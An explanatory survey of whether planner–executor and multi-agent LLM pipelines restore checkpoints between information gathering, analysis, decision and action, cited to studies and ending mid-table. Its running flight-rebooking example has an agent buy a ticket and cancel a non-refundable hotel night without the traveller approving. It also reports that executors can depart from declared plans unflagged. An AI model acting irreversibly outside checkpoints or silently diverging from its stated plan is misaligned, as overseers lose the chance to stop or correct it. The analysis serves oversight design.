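# Whether planner–executor and role-specialized agent pipelines restore boundaries between the stages of automation

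## Stages of automation and what would count as a boundary between them

Automation is the use of machines for work that people would otherwise do. Human factors engineering, which studies how people work with technical systems, treats automation as a matter of degree, since a machine may take over one part of a task and leave the rest to a person. Agents that run on large language models make these parts harder to tell apart. Such an agent receives a goal in plain language and pursues it by calling tools, which are programs that search the web, read files, send messages or spend money. In the most common design, a single model repeatedly gathers facts, interprets them, decides and acts until the task ends.

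Other designs split the work, either between a planner and an executor or among a team of agents with titles such as researcher and verifier. In theory, this looks like a return to the older division of labour. The split matters for oversight because a supervisor needs a point when there is something to check and still time to stop the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which connects decades of automation research to these agents, argues that current ways of overseeing them can erode people's ability to oversee them.

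### The four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes, which later researchers usually call stages. Information acquisition collects data. Information analysis turns the data into an estimate, diagnosis or prediction. Decision selection chooses among possible actions, and action implementation carries out the choice.

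A car journey with a navigation app involves all four stages. The phone collects the car's position and the speed of nearby traffic (acquisition). It predicts the arrival time on each route (analysis) and picks a route (decision selection). The driver then steers, unless the car steers itself (action implementation).

Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the level can differ between stages of the same system. Parasuraman and his co-authors recommend that designers first consider how a given choice affects the performance of the people involved, and then consider factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. For example, a designer has good reason to automate traffic estimates completely but steering much more cautiously, because a wrong estimate delays the driver by ten minutes while a wrong turn of the wheel can cause a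 crash.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) varied how many stages of a task were automated. In their experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and had to find and repair its faults. One group worked without help. A second received an automatic diagnosis and did the rest by hand. A third also received a list of recommended actions. For a fourth, the aid carried out the whole repair once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. Automated support improved performance, and operators felt that their workload was lower. But those with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual work, and operators with any of the three aids tended to trust it too readily.

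Other experiments point to a similar trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation). More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with a poorer grasp of the situation and worse performance when the automation failed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes from this research that people are least likely to lose touch with events when AI helps them understand those events, and most likely to when AI completes an entire function, from gathering data to acting on it.

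The main objection to the model is that real work does not pass through the stages in order. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue that describing automation in levels makes simultaneous activity look sequential. They quote a US Defense Science Board report that describes a mission as a changing set of functions, many of them running at once, each of which either the human or the computer may perform at a given time. They are criticizing the ranking of systems by level, but the objection also applies to stages. A driver keeps reading the road while turning, and what the driver sees can undo a decision already half carried out. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had earlier argued, similarly, that people use plans as a resource for action and not as a script.

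Another objection is empirical. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) doubt that models of this kind describe what operators do in complex plants, and they point out that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Wickens and colleagues concede that there are too few realistic studies and regard the question as open. They dispute Jamieson and Skraaning's follow-up study in a nuclear plant simulator, arguing that it tested failures of the equipment rather than of the automated aid.

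All this is a good reason not to read the stages as a fixed sequence. It is a weaker objection to using them as labels for kinds of work, since comparing fares and buying a ticket are different tasks even when an agent does both within a second. It also means that a sensible boundary between stages has to let work return to an earlier stage.

### A task to follow through the stages

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's Tuesday flight. The traveller asks an agent to rebook for at most $400 and to cancel the hotel night the traveller will miss because of the delay. The work divides into the following stages.

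| Step | Stage |
|---|---|
| Read the cancellation notice and the hotel booking, including its refund terms | Information acquisition |
| Search for replacement flights and their fares | Information acquisition |
| Compare the fares with the $400 limit and work out what each flight means for the hotel | Information analysis |
| Choose a flight and settle which night to cancel | Decision selection |
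| Buy the ticket | Action implementation |
| Cancel the hotel night | Action implementation |

The labels are a little rough. Even the search, for example, involves a small decision about which dates to check. But the last two steps differ from the rest because they spend the traveller's money or give up the traveller's room, and the agent may not be able to reverse them.

### How a ReAct loop mixes the stages

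The single-model design mostly follows the ReAct pattern, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, calls a tool, receives the result as an observation, and starts again. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and found a variation of this pattern in every one. The pattern is so simple that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete loop in 18 lines of code. The loop gets the model's next tool request, runs the tool, stores the output, and repeats until the model sends a request to finish or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

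The mixing is easy to see in the formal definition. At step $t$, the agent has a context $c_t$, which holds the observations and actions so far, and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ that picks the next action from a set $A$. Yao and colleagues enlarge that set to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. A thought is an action $\hat{a}_t$ drawn from $L$. It is added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, but it doesn't change the outside world or produce an observation.

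The design separates text that stays inside the agent ($L$) from calls that reach the outside world ($A$), but each side contains two of the four stages, and one policy produces all four from a single context. $A$ includes both searching for flights (acquisition) and buying one (action implementation), while $L$ includes both working out what a fare means (analysis) and choosing a flight (decision selection).

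On the flight task, a ReAct loop might run as follows.

1. The model writes that it needs a replacement flight and calls the flight search. The search returns three seats: Tuesday at 10 p.m. for $460, Wednesday at 7 a.m. for $340, and Wednesday at 1 p.m. for $385. This round is acquisition.
2. The model writes that the 7 a.m. flight is the cheapest and fits the limit, and in the same response it calls the purchase tool. A confirmation comes back. Analysis, decision selection and action implementation have all happened in one round.
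3. The model writes that Tuesday's room is no longer needed and looks up the hotel booking. The terms allow no refund after noon, and it is now 3 p.m. This is acquisition again, after an action that the new information might have changed.
4. The model calls the tool that cancels the room, with no thought at all. This is action implementation, and no reason for it appears anywhere.

The agent did what the traveller asked. But a traveller who knew about the refund terms might have preferred to pay $60 over the limit, fly on Tuesday night and use the room. No one was offered that choice during the run. There was no decision to approve before the second round, and when the agent made one, it made the purchase call at the same time.

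This is not an artefact of the example. *DeReAct* (2026) uses a prompt that limits the ReAct agent to exactly one thought and one action per response and includes the instruction "Do NOT plan multiple steps ahead." An agent that follows this prompt never produces a plan that a person could review. Round 4 also has a basis in the original design. For tasks with many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought, so some actions come without one.

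They do counter that people can inspect an agent's thoughts and edit them to correct its course. That is real control, and more than a system with hidden reasoning allows. But the person has to interrupt the loop at the right moment, because it does not pause on its own. A developer can also add a prompt that asks for permission before each purchase. The traveller can then approve or reject a $340 ticket, but may not see the $460 seat or the hotel's terms.

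The mixing was deliberate and improved performance. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct beat earlier trained methods by 34 and 10 percentage points. In a hand-labelled sample of answers to factual questions, Yao and colleagues found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors made up a larger share of ReAct's failures (47% against 16%), partly because it sometimes got stuck repeating itself. *SemaClaw* (2026) attributes the loop's strength to self-correction, since an unexpected observation can redirect the work without outside intervention. The same property makes oversight difficult. Any boundary that separates the stages again will interrupt some of this quick correction, so its benefits have to outweigh that loss.

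### Planners, executors and handoffs

A planner is the component that turns a goal into steps, and an executor carries out those steps, usually by calling tools. ReWOO and LLMCompiler, for example, assign these jobs to different parts of the program, while role-specialised teams assign these and other jobs to separate agents. A handoff is the point where one component passes its output to the next.

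A checkpoint is a point at which the system waits for a person to approve, edit or stop its work. Handoffs can occur without checkpoints, since software can pass a plan to another component without anyone reviewing it. A single-model loop can also stop for permission without handing anything to another component.

Whether the handoff from planner to executor falls between decision selection and action implementation depends on what the plan contains. If the plan is "buy the $340 seat on Wednesday's 7 a.m. flight", the decision is complete when the executor receives it. If the plan is "find a suitable flight and buy it", the executor still has to search, compare and choose before it buys, so all four stages remain mixed on its side of the handoff.

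### Four tests of a stage boundary

A stage boundary is a handoff that separates two stages in practice, not only in the system diagram. The four tests below are working criteria for recognising one, not an established standard. They apply to one handoff at a time, because a system can separate one pair of stages but not the next.

1. The earlier stage leaves a separate record. A person can read its result before the next stage begins, without having to pick it out of the later work. For the flight task, this could be a saved note with the fares, the hotel's terms, the chosen flight and the reason for choosing it.

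2. The later component lacks the authority to redo the earlier stage's work. Authority here means what the program permits; an instruction in a prompt, which the model may or may not follow, does not count. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) describes an agent with limits of this type. While it sets up its software environment, the surrounding program accepts only two tools, one that reads files and one that writes them, and rejects any other action. A short list of tools may not be enough, though. An executor that holds nothing but a purchase tool can still overturn the choice of flight if it can enter any flight number it likes.

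3. Any change to the record is visible. Suppose the 7 a.m. flight sells out and the executor buys the 1 p.m. seat for $385. The traveller may be perfectly happy with that. The boundary holds only if the change goes back into the record as a new decision, so that nobody later reads a plan for one flight beside a ticket for another. This is also how the test makes room for the objection about sequence: work may return to an earlier stage as often as it needs to, provided the return leaves a trace.

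4. A person can stop the process there, before the later stage takes effect. A log that the traveller reads the next morning fails this test. The most automated aid in the life-support experiment passes, because it did nothing until the operator confirmed. An earlier version of that simulation, which Manzey and colleagues also describe, is harder to place: its aid went ahead unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed time. The operator could stop it, but only by being quick, and silence counted as consent.

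The ReAct run on the flight task fails all four criteria at the point of purchase. The model outputs the choice and the purchase call together, the same model holds both the search and purchase tools, there is no recorded decision in which a change would be visible, and the run does not pause for the traveller. A permission prompt would add a stopping point but would not fix the other three failures.

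Some designs create only a partial boundary. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) criticises standard ReAct for putting reasoning and action in the same turn, which leaves little room for deliberation. It describes an agent with a separate thinking phase before it acts. The output of that phase is added to the conversation as a reminder for the model that acts next. This records the reasoning separately, but the acting model can still choose something else.

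## How planner–executor systems divide planning from action

A model that reasons before acting can still take actions that don't follow from its reasoning. Planner–executor systems try to prevent this by assigning planning and execution to different components. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, call this approach "decoupled planning and execution" and contrast it with the interleaved loops that follow ReAct.

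ReWOO, LLMCompiler and Plan-and-Act are well-documented examples. Their designers wanted cheaper, faster or more accurate agents and did not aim to improve human oversight. The systems divide the work in quite different places, so it helps to track what each component receives, what it produces and who can change the plan.

### ReWOO writes the whole plan first

ReWOO stands for reasoning without observation. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, divide the agent into a planner, a worker and a solver.

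The planner, a language model, receives the task, a list of tools and some worked examples, and writes the entire plan in one go. Each step has a sentence explaining its purpose and a tool call whose result will go into a numbered placeholder, such as #E1 (E for evidence). Later steps can use that placeholder as an input, so the plan can refer to results that don't exist yet. The worker then makes the tool calls and fills in the placeholders. The solver, another model call, reads the task, the plan and the evidence and writes the answer. Neither the worker nor the solver can change the plan or send it back.

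On the flight task, the planner might write the following before any tool has opened the cancellation notice. `LLM` is one of ReWOO's own tools, a call to a separate language model. The other tool names are made up.

```
Plan: Read the airline's cancellation notice.
#E1 = ReadMessage[cancellation notice]
Plan: Read the hotel booking and its refund terms.
#E2 = ReadBooking[hotel]
Plan: Search for replacement flights.
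#E3 = SearchFlights[route and date in #E1]
Plan: Choose a flight that costs at most $400.
#E4 = LLM[Which flight in #E3 is best for up to $400, given #E2?]
Plan: Buy the chosen flight.
#E5 = BuyTicket[#E4]
Plan: Work out which hotel night the traveller will miss.
#E6 = LLM[Given #E2 and #E4, which night will go unused?]
Plan: Cancel that night.
#E7 = CancelNight[#E6]
```

In one respect this is better than the ReAct run, because the agent looks up the hotel's terms before it buys the ticket rather than after. But the planner has committed the agent to buying a ticket and cancelling a room before it has any fares or refund rules. When #E2 shows that refunds ended at noon, the cancellation is already in the plan and the worker will carry it out. If every seat costs more than $400, #E4 will contain a sentence stating this, which the worker will pass to the purchase tool.

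Xu and colleagues found milder cases of the same problem. One plan was to look up a person on Wikipedia and then have a model extract the person's age from the result, which might not include it. They also describe a household task from ALFWorld in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The planner has no information about which of the many shelves, drawers and cabinets holds a vase, so it has to list every place to look. The researchers accept that planning everything in advance is impractical when the planner has little information about its surroundings.

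### LLMCompiler turns the plan into a graph

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, also use placeholders, but instead of a list, their planner writes a dependency graph showing which tasks need the results of others. A scheduler, which they call the task fetching unit, waits until a task's inputs are ready, fills them in and sends the task to the executor. The scheduler needs no language model. The executor runs tasks in parallel where possible. The joiner then reads the results and either answers the user or sends control back to the planner for a new graph.

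For the flight task, the graph could look like this:

```
$1 = read_message("cancellation notice")
$2 = read_booking("hotel")
$3 = search_flights($1)
$4 = choose_flight($3, $2, limit=400)
$5 = buy_ticket($4)
$6 = cancel_night($2, $4)
join()
```

The first two tasks can run at the same time, which saves a little waiting. `$5` and `$6` can too, because cancelling the night requires the booking and the chosen flight but not the purchase confirmation. The scheduler therefore sends out both tasks as soon as `$4` is ready. If the 7 a.m. seat sells out at that moment, the agent has given up the room without getting a flight. A careful planner could prevent this by making the cancellation depend on the confirmation. But the graph is meant to track which task needs which data, and a cancellation can be unwise even when all its data is available.

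Re-planning can keep the planner from deciding too early. The planner could end the first graph at `$3`, wait for the joiner to return the fares and hotel terms, and then write a second graph that names a particular flight. Kim and colleagues did something similar on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Their agent's two tools only search for items and collect their details, and the agent picks an item to buy afterwards. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 55.6% of 500 shopping tasks, against 35.2% for ReAct, which tended to settle on an item before it had enough information. However, LLMCompiler doesn't require the planner to stop once it has requested this information, so a graph that runs straight through to the purchase is also valid.

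LLMCompiler can stream its plan, so the executor starts the first tasks while the planner is still writing later ones. On one benchmark, streaming made the system up to 1.3 times faster.

### Plan-and-Act rewrites the plan after every action

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee et al., 2025) describes a system for tasks on websites, where a click can change what is available to the agent. The planner receives the user's request and the HTML of the starting page. It writes numbered steps, each with a short justification, and is prompted to describe what to accomplish without listing individual clicks. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the plan has two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor.

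The executor, a separate model, receives the original request, the whole plan, its own past actions and the current page, and produces the next click or keystroke. After each action, the planner receives the new page and the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan for the rest of the task.

This executor has much more information than ReWOO's worker, which gets only a tool name and an input. It has enough to redo the planner's work. Its prompt describes the plan as a roadmap, and the executor has to work out which step it has reached. The plan is advisory because nothing forces the executor to follow it, even though the text is in its context.

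The planner also extracts and stores information. In the GitHub example, it can't name the top contributor until the executor has opened the right page, and then it writes the name into the next plan. In another example, the user wants the number of successful orders for each month of 2022. As the executor scrolls down the report, the planner copies the figures into its successive plans, which serve as the system's memory. The planner's last note gives 11 orders for November, but the executor's final answer gives 5. This may be only a copying error in the paper, but the design has no way to catch such a mismatch, because the executor writes the answer itself and no component compares it with the plan.

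On the flight task, the first plan might be to find a flight for at most $400, buy it and cancel the hotel night. Once the search results are on the page, the planner can change this to "buy the 7 a.m. flight for $340". It then chooses a flight after seeing the information, as in the four-stage model. But the hotel's terms are on another website, so they will influence the choice only if an earlier step sent the executor there.

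A static version of the design is still in use. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tests a planner that writes one plan, from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and an executor that follows it for up to 30 actions. The study compares this pair with a single agent that writes a new plan and its next action together at every step, much as in a ReAct loop. The single agent re-plans as often as Plan-and-Act does, but it has no handoff between planner and executor.

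### Where the four stages end up

The table below sets each component against the four stages, assuming that each system handles the flight task as described above.

| Component | Receives | Produces | Stages it performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWOO planner | Task, tool list, examples | Complete list of steps | Decision selection, before any information arrives |
| ReWOO worker | One tool call at a time | Evidence, purchases, cancellations | All four, including the choice of flight |
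| ReWOO solver | Task, plan, evidence | Final answer | Information analysis, after the actions |
| LLMCompiler planner | Request, tool definitions; later also results | Dependency graph | Decision selection; in later rounds also information analysis |
| LLMCompiler scheduler | Graph, finished results | Tasks with their inputs filled in | None |
| LLMCompiler executor | Tasks that are ready to run | Results, purchases, cancellations | All four, including the choice of flight |
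| LLMCompiler joiner | Results | Answer or request for a new graph | Information analysis, and the decision whether to continue |
| Plan-and-Act planner | Request, current page, earlier plans and actions | New plan after each action | Information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection |
| Plan-and-Act executor | Request, plan, past actions, current page | One browser action | Action implementation, and parts of the other three when a step is vague |

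None of these systems passes work between components in the order of acquisition, analysis, decision and action. In ReWOO, and in LLMCompiler's first round, the planner decides first, and then the component that runs the tools goes through all four stages. Plan-and-Act comes closer to the usual order because its planner reads each new page before revising the plan. But when a step is vague, the executor has to do reasoning that the planner should have done, as Erdogan and colleagues found in the static version of Plan-and-Act with steps such as "analyze the search results".

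One can reasonably read a ReWOO plan as a procedure rather than a decision in the sense of Parasuraman and his co-authors. On that reading, the decision that matters to the traveller is the choice of flight, which comes later, in #E4. Decision selection and action implementation then both happen on the worker's side, so the handoff from the planner doesn't separate them. If the decision is instead the commitment to buy and cancel, the planner made it without seeing the fares or the terms.

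### The original results

The case for ReWOO was mainly about cost. A ReAct loop sends the model its whole history again at every step. Let $\Theta$ be the number of tokens in a text (a token is a word or part of a word). For a question $Q$ that takes $k$ steps, with instructions $C$ and worked examples $S$, Xu and colleagues calculate the input as

$$k\,\Theta(Q) + k\,\Theta(C) + k\,\Theta(S) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(k-j)\,\Theta(T_j + A_j + O_j),$$

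where $T_j$, $A_j$ and $O_j$ are the thought, action and observation at step $j$. In a five-step run, the model reads the first observation four times. ReWOO calls the planner once and the solver once, so its input is roughly

$$2\,\Theta(Q) + 2\,\Theta(C) + \Theta(S) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\Theta(P_j + E_j),$$

where $P_j$ is a step of the plan and $E_j$ its evidence. Each piece of evidence goes into the final prompt once. If the steps are of similar length, the history in a ReAct loop grows with the square of the number of steps, while ReWOO's input grows in proportion to it.

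Across six public benchmarks with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate on average. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, ReWOO averaged 1,986 tokens per question with 42.4% accuracy, while ReAct averaged 9,795 tokens with 40.8% accuracy. Tools didn't always improve accuracy. On the trivia benchmark, the model scored 80.6% when it answered from memory, compared with 66.6% for ReWOO and 59.4% for ReAct.

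Xu and colleagues were surprised that planning without seeing evidence could beat reacting to it, so they read 100 failures of each system on HotpotQA and gave each failure one or more labels. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 of ReAct's failures and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often went back and forth between two tools that had both failed, and 18 of its runs hit the token limit, while none of ReWOO's did. But ReWOO more often reached a wrong conclusion from sound evidence (11 cases, compared with 3 for ReAct).

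The ReWOO paper also reports a test in which every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero, while ReWOO still answered about 13% of the questions correctly. The paper presents this as robustness, which is fair for question answering. It is less reassuring for an agent that spends money, because with every tool failing, those answers must have come from the model's memory or from guesses.

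LLMCompiler's gains were also mostly in speed and cost. Compared with a version of ReAct prompted not to repeat calls or stop early, it was 1.8 times faster on HotpotQA and about as accurate (62.0% against 62.5%). On a film recommendation task that needs eight independent searches, it was 3.7 times faster and more accurate (77.1% against 72.5%). ReAct cost 3.4 times as much as LLMCompiler on HotpotQA and 6.7 times as much on the film task.

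Almost all of these tests use questions or puzzles. The tools search, calculate or call another model, and a badly planned search wastes a few seconds at worst, so planning before seeing any tool output does little harm. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks in which the last steps buy or cancel something.

Plan-and-Act worked with real web pages, where the quality of the plan mattered a great deal. Erdogan and colleagues argue that ordinary language models have little training in writing plans for particular websites. They therefore had a teacher model infer plans from records of successful runs, then used these plans to generate 15,000 more. They trained a planner and an executor, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks.

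Erdogan and colleagues' best-trained executor succeeded on 37.0% of the tasks with no planner. Adding an untrained planner lowered the rate to 23.6%, and they suggest that plans poorly suited to the websites can confuse the executor. With a trained planner that wrote one fixed plan, the rate was 43.6%, less than seven points above the executor alone. Re-planning after every action added about ten more points, bringing it to 53.9%, and written reasoning before each plan and action raised it to 57.6%. Some of the fixed plan's gain may come from extra training data, since the agent without a planner did not benefit from the 15,000 synthetic plans.

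### The 2026 re-test

ReWOO and LLMCompiler later got a harder examination. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, used both as baselines for a system of their own, in which program code checks every call against a plan. They ran them with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on four benchmarks:

- ToolSandbox has conversations in which tools depend on device settings. For example, the agent can't send a message while cellular service is off.
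- ComplexFuncBench has multi-step travel requests.
- The multi-turn part of BFCL has conversations in which a required function or value is sometimes missing.
- The retail part of τ²-bench has a simulated customer who wants to cancel, change, return or exchange orders.

Neither system could run on these tasks in its published form. Two of the four changes to ReWOO were technical: tool inputs became structured data, and the planner ran again at each new user message. The other two gave it abilities that the original lacks. It could re-plan up to twice per message after a tool error or missing evidence, and its plans could include a step that asks the user a question or declines the task. Shrestha and colleagues note that without such a step, ReWOO would necessarily fail every test in which the right response is to ask for a missing value or say that the needed tool is unavailable.

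LLMCompiler could already re-plan. Shrestha and colleagues checked its tool inputs before each call, gave its planner and joiner up to two attempts to repair malformed output, and added examples of re-planning and of asking for clarification. They also turned off streaming and ran the calls one at a time, because simultaneous calls could have interfered with each other in the simulated environments. The re-test therefore doesn't measure speed, LLMCompiler's main advantage.

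The plain agent in the table below has no separate planner and calls tools in a loop until it replies. The ToolSandbox scores include partial credit, and the other rows show the percentage of tasks solved in at least two of three runs.

| Benchmark | Plain agent | ReWOO, adapted | LLMCompiler, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | 52.3 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 47.6 | 46.4 | 40.4 |
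| BFCL multi-turn | 34.0 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 47.4 | 44.7 | 30.7 |

ReWOO no longer has an accuracy advantage. Its scores were within three points of the plain agent's on every benchmark, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. It still used fewer tokens, but the saving was 14% to 26% on the three benchmarks with token counts, compared with the 64% originally reported. LLMCompiler did worse than the plain agent on every benchmark except ToolSandbox, and it used 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens. It fell furthest behind in retail, where the agent changes customers' orders. Shrestha and colleagues link its failures to invalid output from the planner or joiner, wrong tool inputs, and turns that ended before the agent had made all the necessary calls.

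This comparison calls for caution because Shrestha and colleagues were testing their own rival system, which beat both, although they started from the official code and gave ReWOO more abilities than it originally had. They acknowledge that a different adaptation of LLMCompiler might have beaten the plain agent. The choice of model also matters. In a separate experiment, language models wrote the plans inside Shrestha and colleagues' system. With gpt-oss-20b, 23% of turns ended because the plan was still invalid after one repair, compared with 4% with GPT-5 mini. Better models may therefore recover much of what LLMCompiler lost.

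The changes to ReWOO may be more informative than its scores. Originally, ReWOO could not change its plan after making it, which worked for quiz questions. In conversations where tools fail and users leave out information, the planner had to be able to change the plan or stop to ask questions as new information came in.

### The designs against the four tests

The four tests of a stage boundary apply here to the designs as published, before a developer adds any pauses or restrictions.

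ReWOO, Plan-and-Act and LLMCompiler each leave a separate record of the plan, except when LLMCompiler streams. ReWOO finishes its plan before the first tool call, and Plan-and-Act writes a new plan before each action. LLMCompiler completes each graph before running it unless it streams, in which case part of the graph may run before the rest is written.

The ReWOO plan includes the step "Buy the chosen flight" but doesn't name the flight. A traveller who wanted to check the choice would need to read #E4, which records it before the purchase call goes out. The most useful place to separate decision from action is therefore between two of the worker's steps, although the system diagram draws the line between the planner and the worker.

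The designs differ most in what they let the later component do. ReWOO's worker can't add, skip or reorder steps, because the program makes the calls that the plan lists. The plan is binding in this respect, although systems built to enforce plans check much more. LLMCompiler's executor is similarly limited, but Kim and colleagues allow a tool to be a language-model agent, and the graph doesn't control what happens inside such a tool. Neither limit protects the choice of flight, since the purchase tool accepts whatever the previous step put into the placeholder. By contrast, Plan-and-Act's executor can click and type anywhere on the page, and is told to follow the plan only in its prompt.

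ReWOO passes the test of visible changes trivially, since no one can change its plan. When LLMCompiler re-plans, it produces a new graph, so a reader who has both graphs can compare them. Plan-and-Act's planner also makes its changes visible by writing new plans, but the executor can depart from a plan without reporting it. Suppose the plan names the 7 a.m. flight and the executor buys the 1 p.m. one. The planner then receives a page confirming a purchase and may go on to book the hotel. Someone who compared the old plan with the ticket would notice the difference, but the system would not flag it. Measurements would be needed to establish how often executors depart from their plans.

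None of the three systems stops for a person, so all of them fail the last test. A developer could add a checkpoint to any of them, but it would work better in some than in others. In ReWOO, a pause between #E4 and #E5 would be far more useful than one in the obvious place, right after the planner, where the person would approve a purchase without seeing a price. In LLMCompiler, a pause between two graphs would work well if the first graph only gathers information.

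Plan-and-Act is the hardest system to add a checkpoint to. The successful runs that Erdogan and colleagues collected for training took eight actions on average, so approving every new plan would mean about eight interruptions for an ordinary web task. Pausing only before purchases and cancellations would be more sensible, but the developer would first need a reliable way to recognise those actions, because the executor works by clicking numbered elements on a page and the button that buys a ticket is numbered like any other element.

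## Whether executors follow the plans they are given

Many agents, like Plan-and-Act's executor, are given a plan they are free to ignore. How much a reviewer learns from reading the plan depends on how closely the agent follows it. Two research teams measured this in controlled studies in 2026. One had a model write a new plan for each task. The other gave an agent the same plan for every task, then altered the plan to see whether the agent's behaviour changed.

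None of the seven models tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

### Three ways to run a task

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three set-ups:

- **Flat ReAct** is the usual loop, with no plan.
- **ReAct with an advisory plan** starts with a model that picks a type of plan and writes one. The loop then receives the plan as part of its prompt.
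- **Routing** also starts with a model that picks a type of plan, but a program then sends the task to an executor built for that type.

There are four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps. A sequential plan can change after the result of each step. A hierarchical plan breaks the task into subgoals and the subgoals into small steps. In search, the planner writes several plans, an executor tries each one from a fresh copy of the environment, and a language model picks the best run.

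Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B three times each on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is the text game about household chores, and Mind2Web and WebArena consist of tasks on websites. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix real bugs reported in open-source software.

### How often agents kept the planned order

To check whether ReAct followed its advisory plan, Oota and colleagues wrote a program that matches planned steps to the actions in a run. The program allows extra actions between steps, but it passes a run only if it can match every step in the planned order. An agent therefore fails if it skips a step, swaps two, or reaches the 24-action limit before the last step.

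The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena row comes from the paper's results table, which the running text contradicts. The text puts all WebArena results between 66% and 69%, with plans averaging fewer than four steps, while the table lists averages of five to seven steps.

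Executors followed the order of steps less often when plans were longer. On Mind2Web, which has by far the most tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept the order in 73% of runs when the plan had fewer than four steps. The rate fell to 39% for four or five steps, 31% for six or seven, and 10% for eight to ten.

An all-or-nothing check would produce a similar fall even if the agent did not gradually forget its plan. If an agent carries out each step as planned with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes a plan of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The 39% for plans of four or five steps implies that $p$ is about 0.81, which would give 26% for six or seven steps and 15% for eight to ten. These figures are not far from what Oota and colleagues observed.

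On ALFWorld, the drop with plan length is too steep for this explanation. Gemma kept the order in 50% of runs with four or five steps but only 5% with six or seven, where the same calculation predicts 36%. The type of plan may be part of the reason. Gemma's sequential plans averaged four steps, and their order was kept 49% of the time. Its hierarchical plans averaged ten steps, and their order was kept less than 1% of the time. Since the hierarchical plans are also longer, the data can't fully separate the effects of plan type and length.

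People also disagree about what counts as keeping the order. Two annotators judged the same 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.35. The program agreed with each annotator about as well (0.31 and 0.34). Oota and colleagues take this as support for the program, and it does suggest that the program is no worse than a person, but such low agreement also means that the percentages above are rough.

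In one of their sample runs, whether the agent followed the plan depends on how one action is counted. The plan was to take one pillow to the sofa and then fetch the second. The agent tried to pick up both pillows at once, put the first on the sofa, and went back for the other. It carried out every planned step in order if the early attempt on the second pillow counts as an extra action, but not if that attempt counts as the start of a later step.

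### What the purpose-built executors enforce

Oota and colleagues did not run the order check on the executors built for each type of plan. They treat these runs as faithful because the program hands out the steps in the planned order.

This guarantee covers which step the executor receives and when, but not whether the executor follows it. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, the prompt for the predefined executor describes each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instructs the model to ignore a step that doesn't match what the task needs. The hierarchical workers and the search executor get similar instructions. On the flight task, such an executor might receive the step "buy the 7 a.m. flight" along with the traveller's original request, and buy the 1 p.m. flight because it seemed better. The program would still record that it had handed out the right step at the right time.

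So the plan is still partly advisory, because the executor can choose what to do at each step, though not which step comes next. Interpreters and state machines can limit that choice by rejecting actions.

Oota and colleagues measured plan adherence as the share of planned steps these executors completed within the action limit. The predefined executor completed 86–93% of its steps on ALFWorld, but only 33–56% on Mind2Web and about 30% on SWE-bench. On Mind2Web, it finished the whole plan in fewer than 10% of runs.

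The sequential executor completed 100% of its steps on ALFWorld and SWE-bench. However, a sequential plan changes as the agent works, and the judge is instructed to use the latest version when scoring. An agent that keeps rewriting its plan to fit what it has done will score well, so the result can't show that the executor followed the first plan.

### Where the gain in success comes from

Purpose-built executors raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld from 48% to 92%. The model's results on all four benchmarks are below, as percentages of tasks solved.

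| Benchmark | Flat ReAct | ReAct with advisory plan | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
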